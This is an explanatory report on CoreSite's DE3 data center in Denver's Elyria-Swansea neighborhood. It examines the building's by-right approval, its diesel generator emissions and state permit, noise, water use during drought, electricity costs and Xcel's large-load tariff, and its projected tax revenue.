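By-right approval lets a company know what it can build before it buys land. CoreSite paid $33 million for a lot whose zoning allowed its project, a purchase that would have been risky if the council could veto the building afterward. Two companies with the same plans also get the same answer, regardless of their influence with the council. The public has a say, at least in principle, when elected officials write the code. By-right rules can also help poorer neighborhoods, since hearings often give opponents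 a chance to delay or block affordable housing.

This defense holds only if the code anticipated what people would build. Denver adopted its current code in 2010, and the officials who allowed storage in industrial districts were not deciding whether to allow a building with 18 MW of computers. According to Oldham, council member Paul Kashmann admitted at a March 2026 committee meeting that the city "did not do enough advance regulation."

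Approval without a hearing also affects some neighborhoods more than others. Watson told Denver7 that Denver's industrial areas are predominantly in communities of color. People who live far from industrial land will rarely have a project like DE3 approved across the street without a hearing, but it can happen on many lots in Elyria-Swansea, where homes and industry have shared the same blocks for more than a century.

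The lack of standards was probably a bigger failure than the lack of a hearing. When staff must approve any plan that meets the code, the city has to protect neighbors through the code itself, and Denver had no rules specific to data centers. A hearing alone might not have helped much, because hearings tend to favor people with free evenings and lawyers. The city could have set limits on noise and generators for every data center and required a hearing only for those within a certain distance of homes. DE3 would have needed a hearing under such a rule, and CoreSite could have known that before it bought the land.

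## What air pollution and noise would the data center add?

DE3's backup diesel generators will produce almost all of the site's air pollution. They would probably emit between two and ten tonnes of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone, and up to a few hundred kilograms of soot in a normal year of testing. The refinery and the highway each emit much more over a year, but the generators emit in short bursts next to homes, a clinic and a park, and all of them could run at once during a power failure. The noise is harder to predict because nobody has published measurements and the cooling equipment has probably not yet run under a full load.

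### What the state permit allows

The city approved the building, but the engines needed a separate state permit. The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Construction Permit* (2025) covers 14 Kohler KD3500 diesel engines of 5,040 horsepower each, about ten times the power of a long-haul truck engine. The whole site must emit less than 25 US tons (about 22.7 metric tonnes) of NOx a year.

CoreSite had a reason to accept that number. Because of Denver's ozone problem, federal rules treat a plant emitting 25 tons or more a year as a major source, which must use stricter controls and offset its pollution. If all 14 engines ran at full power for 500 hours, the most the state allows per engine in a year, they would emit about 230 tons. The division therefore also capped their fuel at 181,679 gallons a year, almost exactly enough to produce 24.9 tons of NOx at full power. The engines would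 burn that in about 54 hours each, so the 500-hour limit has little practical effect.

Testing and maintenance have tighter limits. Each engine may run up to 25 hours a year, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with no more than two running at once. Oldham reported the two-engine limit without mentioning that it doesn't apply in emergencies. During an outage, CoreSite may run all 14 engines, day or night.

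CoreSite may not run the engines to cut its electricity bill or relieve the grid on a hot afternoon unless it applies for new permission and meets the Tier 4 standard. CPR News' *Does the AI boom threaten local air quality?* (2025) reports that some data centers have asked to run their generators at such times, so this restriction is probably one of the permit's more valuable conditions.

The division checks most of this by calculation. CoreSite must record each engine's hours and multiply its fuel use by the manufacturer's emission figures. The only initial exhaust test is a six-minute check of how dark each engine's smoke is. The permit limits the rate at which each engine can emit particulate matter but sets no yearly tonnage limit for it.

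### Why an 18 MW building has 14 engines

Based on its model number, each engine can generate about 3.5 MW of electricity, so 14 could supply 49 MW. DE3 would need about 22 MW if cooling and electrical losses add a fifth to its 18 MW of computing, and seven engines could supply that. CoreSite's sales sheet lists the generators as "N+1", meaning one more than the building needs, which would be eight.

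CoreSite says all 14 engines are for DE3 itself, but its public documents don't explain the other six. Most likely, separate groups of engines back up separate parts of the building, so each engine runs well below full capacity and one breakdown doesn't cut power to anyone's servers. The first phase fits this explanation, since by June 2026 CoreSite had installed six engines, totaling about 21 MW, to support 6 MW of computing.

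The state may get another chance to review the eight remaining engines. Permission for each phase expires if CoreSite doesn't start that phase within 18 months of July 17, 2025, or of the date scheduled in its application. Unless the application gave later dates, the deadline is January 17, 2027, though the division can extend it.

### Did the neighborhood's pollution change the permit?

Colorado's Environmental Justice Act of 2021 ordered more modeling and monitoring of new pollution sources in disproportionately impacted communities. The state's air quality commission put this into effect in July 2023 and gave the most protection to a subset of these places, which it calls Cumulatively Impacted Communities. The state requires computer modeling of how pollution from certain new sources there would spread (*5 Colo. Code Regs. § 1001-5-B-III*).

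DE3 is in one of these communities, and its application included air pollution modeling. The permit requires exhaust stacks at least 47 to 51 feet high and a fence around a zone used in the model. The daytime rule and the two-engine limit may also have come from the modeling, since both reduce peak pollution nearby. But the permit doesn't give the pollution levels predicted at the clinic or the housing.

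Because of the neighborhood's status, the division also had to require "reasonably available" pollution controls. It decided that the ordinary federal standard for emergency engines was enough. The extra protection may therefore have affected how CoreSite can run the engines, but it did not make them cleaner. CoreSite's environmental justice summary could not have influenced the decision, because the company filed it in February 2026, seven months after the state issued the permit.

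Three environmental groups sued the commission in 2023. In Earthjustice's *Complaint of GreenLatinos, 350 Colorado, and Earthworks*, they argued that the new rule breaks the Act by letting most polluters pay a fee toward community monitoring instead of monitoring their own sites. DE3's permit, which requires no air monitor at the fence, looks like an example of what they objected to. The federal government was also examining the state's permitting. In an agreement with Colorado, EPA (2025) said that it opened a civil rights review of the air program in 2022 and planned to hear from North Denver residents.

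Some other states have examined data center generators more closely. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Technical Support Document for Approval Order No. 24AQ-E036* (2024) covers two generators at a data center in Quincy. It estimates their diesel soot separately, with a precision finer than a thousandth of a ton, and compares the modeled cumulative effects with air quality standards. CoreSite has already been through a similar public review for one of its own buildings in California, where the review for the City of Santa Clara's *CoreSite SV9 Data Center Project* included an air quality study and a noise and vibration study.

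Residents should probably have had a chance to comment on DE3's permit. The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division's *Notice of a Proposed Construction Permit Warranting Public Comment* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on engines for an EdgeConneX data center in Douglas County, south of Denver. The division sought comment because EdgeConneX wanted an enforceable emissions cap to avoid other requirements. DE3's permit has the same kind of cap, but accounts of the dispute don't mention a comment period.

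### How much cleaner is Tier 4?

The Tier 2 standard took effect for engines of this size in 2006, and the final Tier 4 standard for large generators followed in 2015. Federal rules still allow Tier 2 for emergency engines because these engines are supposed to run rarely. Most backup generators at US data centers are Tier 2, according to a March 2026 report by the nonprofit Better Data Center Project that Oldham cited.

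The federal Tier 2 limits are 6.4 grams of NOx and hydrocarbons combined, and 0.20 grams of particles, per kilowatt-hour of engine output. For large generators, Tier 4 lowers these to 0.67 grams of NOx alone and 0.03 grams of particles. The permit's combined limit of 4.7 grams per horsepower-hour matches the Tier 2 limit after unit conversion and rounding. Its particle limit of 0.2 grams per horsepower-hour is about a third higher than the Tier 2 limit of 0.15, apparently also because of rounding.

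A 5,040-horsepower engine produces about 3,758 kilowatts of mechanical power. Fourteen of them running for 25 hours each produce about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours. Multiplying that by 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour gives 8.4 tonnes.

| Scenario | NOx, Tier 2 | NOx, Tier 4 | Particles, Tier 2 | Particles, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, 25 hours per engine at full power | 8.4 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes | 260 kg | 40 kg |
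| Testing, 10 hours per engine at full power | 3.4 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes | 105 kg | 16 kg |
| One 24-hour outage with the building drawing 22 MW | 3.4 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes | 105 kg | 16 kg |

The Tier 2 NOx column includes some hydrocarbons, so it slightly overstates the difference. The 10-hour row is based on CoreSite's statement that generators at its other locations run for an average of as few as 10 hours a year. With only the first six engines installed, testing each for 25 hours would produce 3.6 tonnes at the Tier 2 limit.

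The manufacturer's figures in the permit give a different estimate of testing emissions, which depends heavily on engine load. At full power, each engine emits about 66 pounds of NOx an hour, so testing every engine for 25 hours would emit 10.5 tonnes in total. At three-quarters power, each emits 30 pounds an hour, for a total of 4.8 tonnes. The full-power rate can legally exceed the Tier 2 limit because the limit applies to a weighted average across several power levels, and full power has little weight. CoreSite could roughly halve its testing emissions by avoiding full power wherever its maintenance rules allow.

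The permit's figures for a 24-hour outage match the table if all 14 engines share the load at about half power. If seven engines carried it near full power, they would emit about 5 tonnes. A half-empty building would emit roughly half as much as a full one. The state also limits NOx to 2.2 tons a month in the first year, so a day-long outage could put a busy building over that limit.

Tier 4 engines would not always achieve the full reduction. They usually control NOx with selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. The catalyst does little in the first minutes after a start because it has to heat up, so the reduction would be large in a long outage but smaller in short tests.

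The technology is available locally. EdgeConneX proposed these catalysts for 15 of its 19 new engines, according to the Colorado Air Pollution Control Division. It may have needed them to keep a larger site under its cap, while CoreSite could stay under 25 tons without them. A Colorado bill that would have set standards for data centers' backup systems failed in 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*.

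### Is it like an office building?

Erick Bromfield, CoreSite's vice president of acquisitions and development, told a council committee in 2024 that data centers are "not really too different from a big office building, 99% of the time," CPR News reported. The remaining 1% is about 88 hours a year. The state allows 25 hours of testing a year for each of the 14 engines. Using all of those hours would take 175 hours if CoreSite tested the engines in pairs, or 350 if it tested them one at a time, which is 2% to 4% of the year. At 10 hours per engine, which is closer to CoreSite's practice elsewhere, testing would take 0.8% to 1.6% of the year. Bromfield's figure is therefore about right if CoreSite follows that practice in Denver, but too high if it uses all the hours the state allows.

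DE3 will have only about 20 long-term employees, so CoreSite's claim that an average office brings more traffic is easy to believe. But if an office of the same size had 600 workers, each driving 20 miles a day in a car that emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, their cars would emit about 0.6 tonnes a year across the city. DE3's generators would emit around three times as much at one address, even if each ran for only 10 hours a year at three-quarters power.

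CoreSite compares more favorably with the neighborhood's larger sources of pollution. Refineries of Suncor's size typically emit several hundred tons of NOx a year, so DE3's testing would add up to a few percent of Suncor's emissions. Interstate 70 passes a few blocks to the south. If it carries 150,000 vehicles a day and they average half a gram of NOx per mile, each mile of the highway produces about 27 tonnes a year. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because it depends heavily on the number and age of the trucks, but the highway would still emit more than the tests.

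The ranking reverses while the engines are running, because two of them at full power emit about 60 kilograms of NOx an hour and that mile of highway averages about three. Bucket List Community News reported that Harmony Cummings, who directs a neighborhood center, says DE3 is 75 feet from the senior housing and within 150 feet of the park, a recreation center, the clinic and the Vina apartments. If the senior building has four or five floors, its upper windows could be close to the height of the exhaust outlets.

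CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told CPR News that the company turned the generators toward the inside of the property and chose their position after wind and noise studies. She also said that nearby businesses, including a shop that tests heavy trucks' emissions, run diesel engines far more often. That may well be true, but each truck engine is much smaller than one of the data center's generators.

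### Would more people end up in the hospital?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in humans. The classification is based on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk at a given exposure. Much of that evidence comes from miners, railroad workers and truckers who breathed exhaust on the job for years. People living near engines that run a few dozen hours a year breathe much less of it, so any added cancer risk from testing is probably very small.

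Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition is more worried about breathing problems. He told Oldham that exhaust during outages could send more people to the hospital. Fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, one of the gases in NOx, can trigger asthma attacks within hours or days, so a short burst of exhaust could harm someone with severe asthma even if the yearly total is low. A state-funded study published in February 2025 found that the neighborhood's asthma hospitalization rate was already significantly above Denver's average, CPR News reported.

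Routine engine testing is unlikely to cause a detectable rise in hospital visits. Running two engines on a weekday afternoon might still trigger symptoms in a few people downwind, but most of them would use an inhaler rather than go to the hospital.

Espino's fear is more reasonable for a long outage, which is the case he described. All the engines could run through a hot night, when residents without air conditioning would have their windows open. If the neighborhood lost power too, many more people would open theirs. Long outages seem to be rare, since the engines at CoreSite's other sites run only 10 hours a year. The US Department of Energy has warned that blackouts could become far more frequent by 2030, but it was arguing for more fossil fuel plants, so the warning is not a neutral forecast for Denver.

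Residents and journalists also cite a projection of about 600,000 asthma cases a year from US data centers. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech made that projection in a study that also projected up to 1,300 premature deaths and more than $20 billion a year in health costs. CPR News said the projection was for 2030 and Oldham said 2028, perhaps because they used different drafts of the study. The researchers estimated pollution from backup generators and from the power plants that supply data centers, then estimated the illness it would cause nationwide. The 600,000 cases are probably episodes of asthma symptoms, so one person could have many of them.

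Google, Microsoft and Meta said the researchers overestimated how much data centers use their generators and ignored the companies' investments in renewable energy. Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers, replied that solar and wind power elsewhere do not reduce diesel exhaust near a data center. His argument is reasonable for Race Street, but the companies' objection about generator use could still apply to the national total.

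The harm DE3 causes locally depends on how often its 14 engines run, where the wind carries the exhaust, and who lives there. Dividing the national total by the number of data centers or megawatts wouldn't give DE3's share, because much of the projected harm comes from power plants, which may be many miles from the buildings they serve. National models also usually work with areas the size of a county, so they can't distinguish an apartment across the street from one ten miles away. DE3's effect on its neighbors could be above or below its proportional share, and the modeling in the permit application would be a much better starting point for estimating it.

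### How loud will it be?

The generators will be the loudest equipment but will rarely run. The cooling equipment will probably bother neighbors more from day to day because it runs around the clock. DE3 has rooftop air units and five cooling towers, whose fans and falling water make a steady sound. Neighbors are most likely to notice the noise at night, when traffic is lighter.

Denver's noise limit for most homes is 55 dB(A) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 50 dB(A) overnight, according to the city health department's *Noise Program* web page. The department puts rainfall at 40 decibels and ordinary speech at 60. An increase of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud to most people.

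Neither CoreSite's community page nor its question-and-answer sheet gives sound levels for the equipment. Manufacturers often sell enclosures for large generators rated at about 75 dB(A) from 23 feet away. In open air, a generator in one of these enclosures would measure about 65 dB(A) at 75 feet and 59 dB(A) at 150 feet, both above the daytime limit. Walls and better silencers could reduce the noise a lot, and CoreSite says it considered noise when it placed the generators. The city's web page mentions 18 exemptions from the noise rules but names only two, snow removal and emergency sirens, so it doesn't show whether emergency generators are exempt.

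Low-frequency hum is a particular problem because dB(A) measurements give less weight to deep sounds. At 100 hertz, the meter subtracts about 19 decibels, so a 65-decibel hum counts as only 46 dB(A) and would be legal all night. This adjustment suits human hearing fairly well for most quiet sounds, but low frequencies also pass through walls and windows more easily than high ones, so a hum within the legal limit could still keep a neighbor awake.

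Denver revised its noise rules in February 2025. Residents no longer have to give their names or describe how a noise affects them for the city to act. The revision also lets existing noise sources in mixed-use areas stay as loud as they were, even if new buildings go up around them, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver moves closer to changing noise ordinance* (2025). DE3 was not operating then and stands on industrial land, so the provision may not cover it. If CoreSite tried to rely on it, whether DE3 or the senior housing opened first could become a legal question.

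By July 2026, nearby residents were reporting low-frequency generator noise, and a local science teacher was using a grant to study the sound around the site, according to City Cast Denver. CoreSite had announced its first generator tests a month earlier, so the generators are a plausible source, as is construction equipment. The state allows generator tests only during the day, so a hum that continues past 7 p.m. would probably come from something else. The residents' reports don't establish how loud the building will be in normal use.

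Noise measurements taken only after the data center opens may not show how much noise it adds. *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring* (Nelson, 2025) found that a single spot measurement in Prince William County, Virginia, could not separate data center noise from traffic. It also reported very high levels at 90 hertz between about 3 and 7 a.m., which a short daytime visit would have missed. Elyria-Swansea has two interstates and a rail line, so an inspector there would also have difficulty isolating the data center's noise. Several days of recordings that separate the frequencies, taken both before and after the opening, would give a much clearer answer. CoreSite expects to open the data center in late 2026, which leaves little time for the first set of recordings.

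## How much water and electricity would it use, and who pays?

At full load, DE3 would use 18 MW for its customers' computers, probably about 22 MW in all, and 230,000 gallons of water a day. CoreSite expects to use about half that in practice. The water use would be a tiny share of Denver's supply but several times what data centers in the area typically use. CoreSite says it would pay for any new substation on the site. That promise does not cover the power plants and shared transmission lines that Xcel Energy builds as demand grows, and the rules Colorado is considering for those costs may not apply to DE3.

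### Which megawatt figure is right?

Published power figures for the project range from 18 to about 200 MW, mostly because some cover one building and others cover three, and some exclude cooling.

| Figure | Source | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 MW | CoreSite | DE3, computers only |
| 60 MW | CoreSite's sales sheet | All three buildings, computers only |
| 66 MW | CoreSite's question-and-answer sheet | All three buildings; unclear whether it includes cooling |
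| 75 MW | CoreSite, through Denver7 | All three buildings, with cooling and losses |
| About 200 MW | Morey Wolfson, in The Denver Gazette | No published support |

The 66 MW figure is the hardest to interpret. If it were the total draw, cooling and electrical losses would add only 10% to 60 MW of computing, which would be very efficient for a building with chillers. CoreSite may instead have slightly increased the computing it plans. The 75 MW figure could be the total draw for 60 MW of computing if cooling and losses added a quarter. Denver7 described the other two buildings as elsewhere in Denver, but DE4 and DE5 would stand on the same lot.

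Wolfson, the energy analyst who spoke at the February meeting, said the three buildings would use 200 MW, as much power as the city of Boulder. Nothing CoreSite has published supports that figure. He may have been thinking of backup generators. DE3's 14 engines can produce about 49 MW, so a campus three and a half times as large might have 170 MW of backup capacity. Much of that would be spare.

His comparison works better if it covers only Boulder's homes. One megawatt can power 1,100 typical homes, according to an Xcel figure in the Colorado Municipal League's *Tracking the impact of data centers*. If the campus drew half of 75 MW, it would use as much electricity as about 41,000 homes. Boulder has more than 40,000 residential customers, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026), but it also has 5,000 business customers.

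Denver7 reported in a headline that the data center could use more power than Denver's airport. Denver International Airport (2025) confirms that it uses 45 MW, so the headline is true only if the full campus runs near its maximum. At full load, DE3 alone would draw about half as much power as the airport. At the 50% load CoreSite expects, DE3 would draw about a quarter as much, and even the full campus would draw less than the airport.

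DE3 would still be a large customer. At half load it would use about 96 million kilowatt-hours a year. Walmart's 53 stores and related facilities in Xcel's Colorado territory together use about 150 million, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission.

### How does the cooling work?

Fans push the servers' hot air over coils filled with cold water, which absorbs the heat. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move that heat into a second loop of water. The second loop runs to the cooling towers, where the water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates. Evaporation removes a lot of heat, so the remaining water cools and returns to the chillers.

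In cold weather, the towers can cool the water enough for the chillers to slow down or stop. CoreSite calls this water-side economization in its sales sheet. It saves electricity, but the towers still evaporate water.

When the water evaporates, its minerals stay behind and would eventually coat the equipment, so the operator regularly drains some of the concentrated water and replaces it with fresh water. CoreSite says about 75% of its cooling water evaporates. If it drains the rest, the discharge would be about 57,500 gallons a day at full load, with roughly four times the mineral concentration of tap water. The discharge from cooling towers also contains small amounts of chemicals that control corrosion and bacteria, and it usually goes to the sewer. CoreSite doesn't discuss the discharge in its materials for residents.

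They say that the evaporated water returns as precipitation. That is true, but most of it will fall far from Denver's reservoirs, so the city's water system loses it. The drained water is easier to recover, because a treatment plant can clean it and return it to the river for users downstream.

CoreSite's power and water figures are consistent with each other. Running 18 MW of computers for a day takes 432,000 kilowatt-hours, and 230,000 gallons of water a day is about 870,000 liters, or about 2 liters per kilowatt-hour. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the computers' heat would take about 650,000 liters. That is three-quarters of the daily water use, the same share that CoreSite says evaporates.

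The average of 115,000 gallons a day is less certain. It is exactly half the maximum, so CoreSite probably based it on its usual 50% rate of use. Heavier computing would raise average water use almost in proportion.

CoreSite could have avoided most of this water use. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that air-cooled chillers use no water but more electricity, while water-cooled chillers with towers generally use the most water. CoreSite says it typically chooses water cooling because it uses less electricity. Using less electricity also saves some water at coal and gas plants, which need water to generate it. The Sun cited a projection that data centers in five Western states could use an additional 21,600 acre-feet of water a year on site by 2035, or 89,700 including the water used by power plants. (An acre-foot is about 325,900 gallons.) The saving will shrink as wind and solar farms, which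 need no cooling water, replace coal and gas plants.

### Is that a lot of water in a drought?

DE3's average of 115,000 gallons a day would supply about 2,300 people at home, using a rough figure of 50 gallons per person for indoor use. A single-family house uses about 200 gallons a day, according to a June fact check by The Colorado Sun (2026), so DE3's average would equal the use of about 575 houses. The full campus at its maximum of 805,000 gallons a day would equal the use of about 4,000.

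Denver Water's customers use about 180 million gallons a day. DE3 would add 0.06% to that on average and 0.13% at full load. The whole campus would add less than 0.5% at its maximum.

Compared with other data centers, though, DE3 would use a lot of water. It is expected to average about 129 acre-feet a year. Fourteen data centers in Denver and Aurora averaged between one and 40, according to Denver Post figures cited by the Colorado Municipal League. Some of those are probably much smaller than DE3, or use air cooling.

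CoreSite's own comparisons make its water use look smaller. It says one peach grower in Palisade uses about 288,000 gallons a day, and that a soft drink plant once proposed near the airport would have used 3.4 million. But Palisade is on the other side of the mountains, where growers irrigate for only part of the year and don't use Denver's treated drinking water. The soft drink plant would have been a better comparison, but it was never built.

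The data center is due to open during a severe drought. From April through July 2026, the streams that supply Denver Water carried 22% of their normal flow, the lowest in 110 years of records, according to the Platte Canyon Water and Sanitation District (2026). Denver Water declared a Stage 1 drought in March, asked customers to cut their use by 20%, and added temporary drought pricing. It then banned lawn watering from October 1. Denver Water (2026) reported that its reservoirs were 67% full on October 5, compared with an average of 90% for that date.

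Turning off the sprinklers cut daily water use by about 50 million gallons within days, more than 400 times DE3's expected daily use, so keeping the data center closed would barely affect the reservoirs.

Residents can still reasonably object to being treated differently from the data center. A family that waters its lawn faces a penalty starting at $500, while the data center can evaporate water all day. Denver Water's *Lawn watering ends Oct. 1. Turn off spray irrigation* lists rules for lawns, car washes and restaurants but none for cooling towers. The difference has a practical basis, since a lawn can go brown for a season but servers can't run without cooling. However, that also makes a data center's demand harder to cut if the drought gets worse.

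Water utilities size their pipes and treatment plants more for maximum demand than for average demand. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that data centers concentrate their water use on the hottest days of the year, and that a large one with evaporative cooling can often need more than a million gallons on a summer day. DE3's maximum is less than a quarter of that, but it would probably come when Denver's other customers also need the most water. The building will store about 115,000 gallons, enough for 12 hours at full load, so it could get through a short interruption.

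New water customers often pay a connection charge, called a tap fee, toward this capacity. CoreSite says it has a supply agreement with Denver Water, but its public materials don't give the terms, so it is unclear whether the company is paying its full share.

For Colorado as a whole, electricity is the larger issue. Will Toor, director of the state energy office, told The Gazette that in a decade, cooling data centers might take about 6,000 acre-feet of water a year, around 0.1% of what the state consumes. Data centers could use as much as 20% of the state's electricity.

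### Who would pay for a new substation?

Xcel serves DE3 from two existing substations, North and Poder, so the data center doesn't need its own. Substations lower the voltage of electricity from transmission lines for local use. Poder is at East 51st Avenue and Columbine Street, a few blocks from the data center. Xcel planned it to improve reliability and meet future needs in Elyria-Swansea, Globeville, Five Points and nearby areas, according to Xcel Energy's *Poder Substation Project*.

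The data center will therefore share equipment with the homes around it. CoreSite doesn't say how much of the two substations' capacity DE3 would use. It lists an upstream transmission investment among the project's benefits and says this will give the neighborhood more reliable power without affecting residential rates, but it doesn't describe the equipment or give its cost.

If CoreSite builds DE4 and DE5, it would work with Xcel to add a substation for the campus alone. All three buildings would use it, which would free capacity at North and Poder. CoreSite says it would pay 100% of the construction cost and of any system upgrades "directly attributed to the substation". Utilities normally recover the cost of shared substations from all their customers, so this promise is valuable. For example, Xcel's customers would pay for its $5 billion plan to improve the local grid, which included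 35 new substations, according to The Prowers Journal's *Building a grid good enough to support thousands of new EVs*.

The promise depends on two buildings that CoreSite may never build. Without them, DE3 will keep using the neighborhood's substations.

### How can a data center raise other people's bills?

A utility builds power plants and transmission lines to meet the demand it expects, then charges its customers for the cost plus a return for its investors. If the utility already has spare capacity, a new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed costs. But if the utility has to build new plants that cost more than the new customer pays toward them, the other customers pay the difference.

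The risk is greater when the expected data centers never connect. Developers often approach several utilities at once to see which can connect them first. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in April that in one six-month period in 2024 and 2025, seven potential data center customers withdrew requests to Xcel for a total of 4,000 MW, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500 MW. If Xcel had built plants for the first group, its existing customers could have had to pay for them.

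DE3 is too small to make much difference to customers' bills by itself. In August 2025, the state utility commission approved a plan for more than 6,000 MW of new generation. Its chair, Eric Blank, called the plan "an over $15 billion commitment from customers," CBS News reported. That is about $2.5 million per megawatt. At that price, 22 MW for DE3 would cost $55 million, or $34 for each of Xcel's 1.6 million Colorado customers if CoreSite paid none of it. The true cost might be two or three times higher, because DE3 needs power around the clock and wind and solar farms don't always produce at full capacity. But customers would pay it over decades, and CoreSite's electricity bills would cover much or all of it.

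The combined effect of many data centers could be much larger. Xcel expects large customers to account for two-thirds of its new demand and says it needs 950 MW of new generation for them over five years. DE3's full draw equals about 2% of that 950 MW.

Residents' bills may also rise for other reasons. In November 2025, Xcel asked to raise the average household's electricity bill by 9.9%, or about $9.94 a month, according to Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*. DE3 wasn't open then, so it can't have had much to do with the request.

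### What has the state decided?

Xcel originally sought permission to add up to 14,000 MW at a cost of $22 billion. The commission approved only 6,000 MW because it worried that Xcel would build for data centers that never came. Some of the approved capacity will replace an old coal plant, so the total isn't a measure of data center demand.

In its written decision that November, the commission said existing customers should not bear the risk that large new customers won't arrive or won't pay for their effects on the grid. Xcel can now include such customers in its forecasts only after they sign a contract. Xcel wanted these protections to start at 100 MW, but the commission chose 50 MW, according to the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *JTS Phase 1 Written Decision Summary* (2025).

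The commission also told Xcel to propose a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very large customers. Xcel filed one on April 2, 2026. The Colorado Sun reported its main terms:

- Customers would sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80% of the power they had agreed to buy, even if they used less.
- They would pay for all the new generation they needed and for the lines connecting them to the grid, plus a share of upgrades that also benefit others.
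- They would put down a deposit equal to six months of operations.
- Anyone leaving early would owe all the minimum monthly bills left on the contract.

The commission suspended the tariff on April 30 to examine it. In June it admitted many parties to the case, including Google, Walmart, GreenLatinos and the City of Denver, which said the proposal could shift costs among customers. The *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026) shows that advocates were still gathering public comments in October, so the commission had probably not made a final decision by then.

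Joseph Pereira, who directs the state's consumer advocate office, called the proposal "a good framework". The Southwest Energy Efficiency Project and Rewiring America asked for stronger protections for households, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*. Montalbano, in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, argued that strict terms might instead lead data centers to bypass the grid and leave other customers paying more. That could happen if Xcel had already built capacity for them or had spare capacity to sell, but it is much less likely if Xcel waits for signed contracts before building.

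### Do data centers pay their own way?

Xcel representative Nathan Steele told Arapahoe County leaders that data centers "do not raise your (electricity) rates" and "pay their own way," Harford (2026) reported in September in *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*. Jack Ihle, Xcel's vice president for data centers, made a similar case for the tariff in April, saying large customers would pay for the generation and transmission that Xcel adds to serve them.

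Ihle's argument is reasonable for customers who sign contracts under the tariff, provided that Xcel calculates their costs correctly. Steele's argument is too broad, because the tariff wasn't in force when the commission took up the case and would not cover every data center. The typical data center in Colorado needs 18 to 40 MW, according to the Colorado Municipal League, so a 50 MW threshold would miss most of them. Ten buildings the size of DE3 would together need 220 MW, but none would reach the threshold. Martucci (2026) reported in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the average threshold in such tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025, so other states may leave similar gaps.

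The commission's newsletter says that new customers using 20 to 50 MW "may also be subject to the tariff". DE3's computers would use 18 MW, but the site would draw about 22 MW in total, just inside that range. The tariff may still not apply, because Xcel agreed to serve the site before the rules existed.

The full campus would exceed 50 MW at its maximum, but not at the 50% use CoreSite expects. The tariff's application could therefore depend on whether Xcel counts the power CoreSite reserves or the power it uses, and on whether Xcel treats the three buildings as one customer. If CoreSite builds one substation to serve all three, it will be harder to argue that they are separate customers.

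## What do the city and the neighborhood gain from it?

Denver could collect around $8 million a year in taxes from DE3 if customers fill the building. That is a useful sum, but much less than CoreSite's community page suggests, and nobody has promised any of it to Globeville, Elyria and Swansea (GES). The neighborhood gets a cleaner lot, new sidewalks and landscaping, $50,000 for community facilities, and any of the roughly 20 permanent jobs that go to residents.

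### How much tax would it bring in?

CoreSite's figure of $200 million over 20 years comes from the city's economic development office. In a 2024 presentation, the office said the project would bring up to $2.25 billion in investment, which "could subsequently generate over $200 million" in additional local tax from the project and its customers, 9News reported. That estimate was for all three buildings.

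CoreSite's question-and-answer sheet credits the $200 million to the "DE3 campus", as does a CoreSite fact sheet. But CoreSite's community page credits it to DE3 alone. It also describes the whole amount as sales and use taxes, with another $5.5 million a year in property taxes on top. (Use tax applies to goods that a company buys elsewhere without paying Denver's sales tax and then uses in the city.)

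The community page is almost certainly wrong to credit the full $200 million to DE3. The building would have 30% of the campus's computing power, so its share of the $2.25 billion would be about $675 million. At Denver's sales tax rate of 5.15%, raising $200 million would take about $3.9 billion in taxable purchases, nearly six times that share. Officials told a council committee that the revenue would come from construction materials and from equipment that customers replace every five to ten years, according to Citizen Portal's *Denver's New Data Center Promises Energy Efficiency and Economic Growth* (2024), an AI-written summary. Customers would therefore buy two to four sets of equipment over 20 years, but CoreSite would construct the building only once.

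A fairer figure for DE3 is 30% of the $200 million, which is $60 million, or about $3 million a year. Even that could be too high, because the city assumed the maximum investment in its estimate. The other $140 million depends on DE4 and DE5, which CoreSite may never build.

The property tax figure is easier to believe. Commercial owners in Denver pay very roughly 2% of a property's value each year, so $5.5 million would be the yearly tax on a property worth about $275 million. DE3 is expected to cost more than $250 million.

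CoreSite says it has generated more than $5 million in tax for Denver in its 20-plus years there, not counting what its customers paid. Under the forecast, DE3 would pay more property tax in one year than the company's total so far. The two figures are consistent because DE1 and DE2 are much smaller, but CoreSite's record in Denver can't confirm the forecast.

The company's representative also told the council in 2024 that data centers had transformed struggling parts of Loudoun County, Virginia, according to Citizen Portal. Loudoun has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, so its experience is weak evidence of what one 18 MW building would do for Denver.

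### Who would receive the money?

The question-and-answer sheet says the revenue will support Denver's public schools and libraries, "special districts like Denver Water and Denver Fire", and city priorities such as affordable housing. That list is partly wrong, because Denver Water gets its money from water bills and connection charges, not taxes, and the fire department is part of the city government, not a separate district.

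Denver's schools receive more than half of a typical property tax bill in the city. But Colorado generally reduces its aid to a school district as the district's own tax base grows, so the schools would probably keep only part of the gain from the data center's property taxes.

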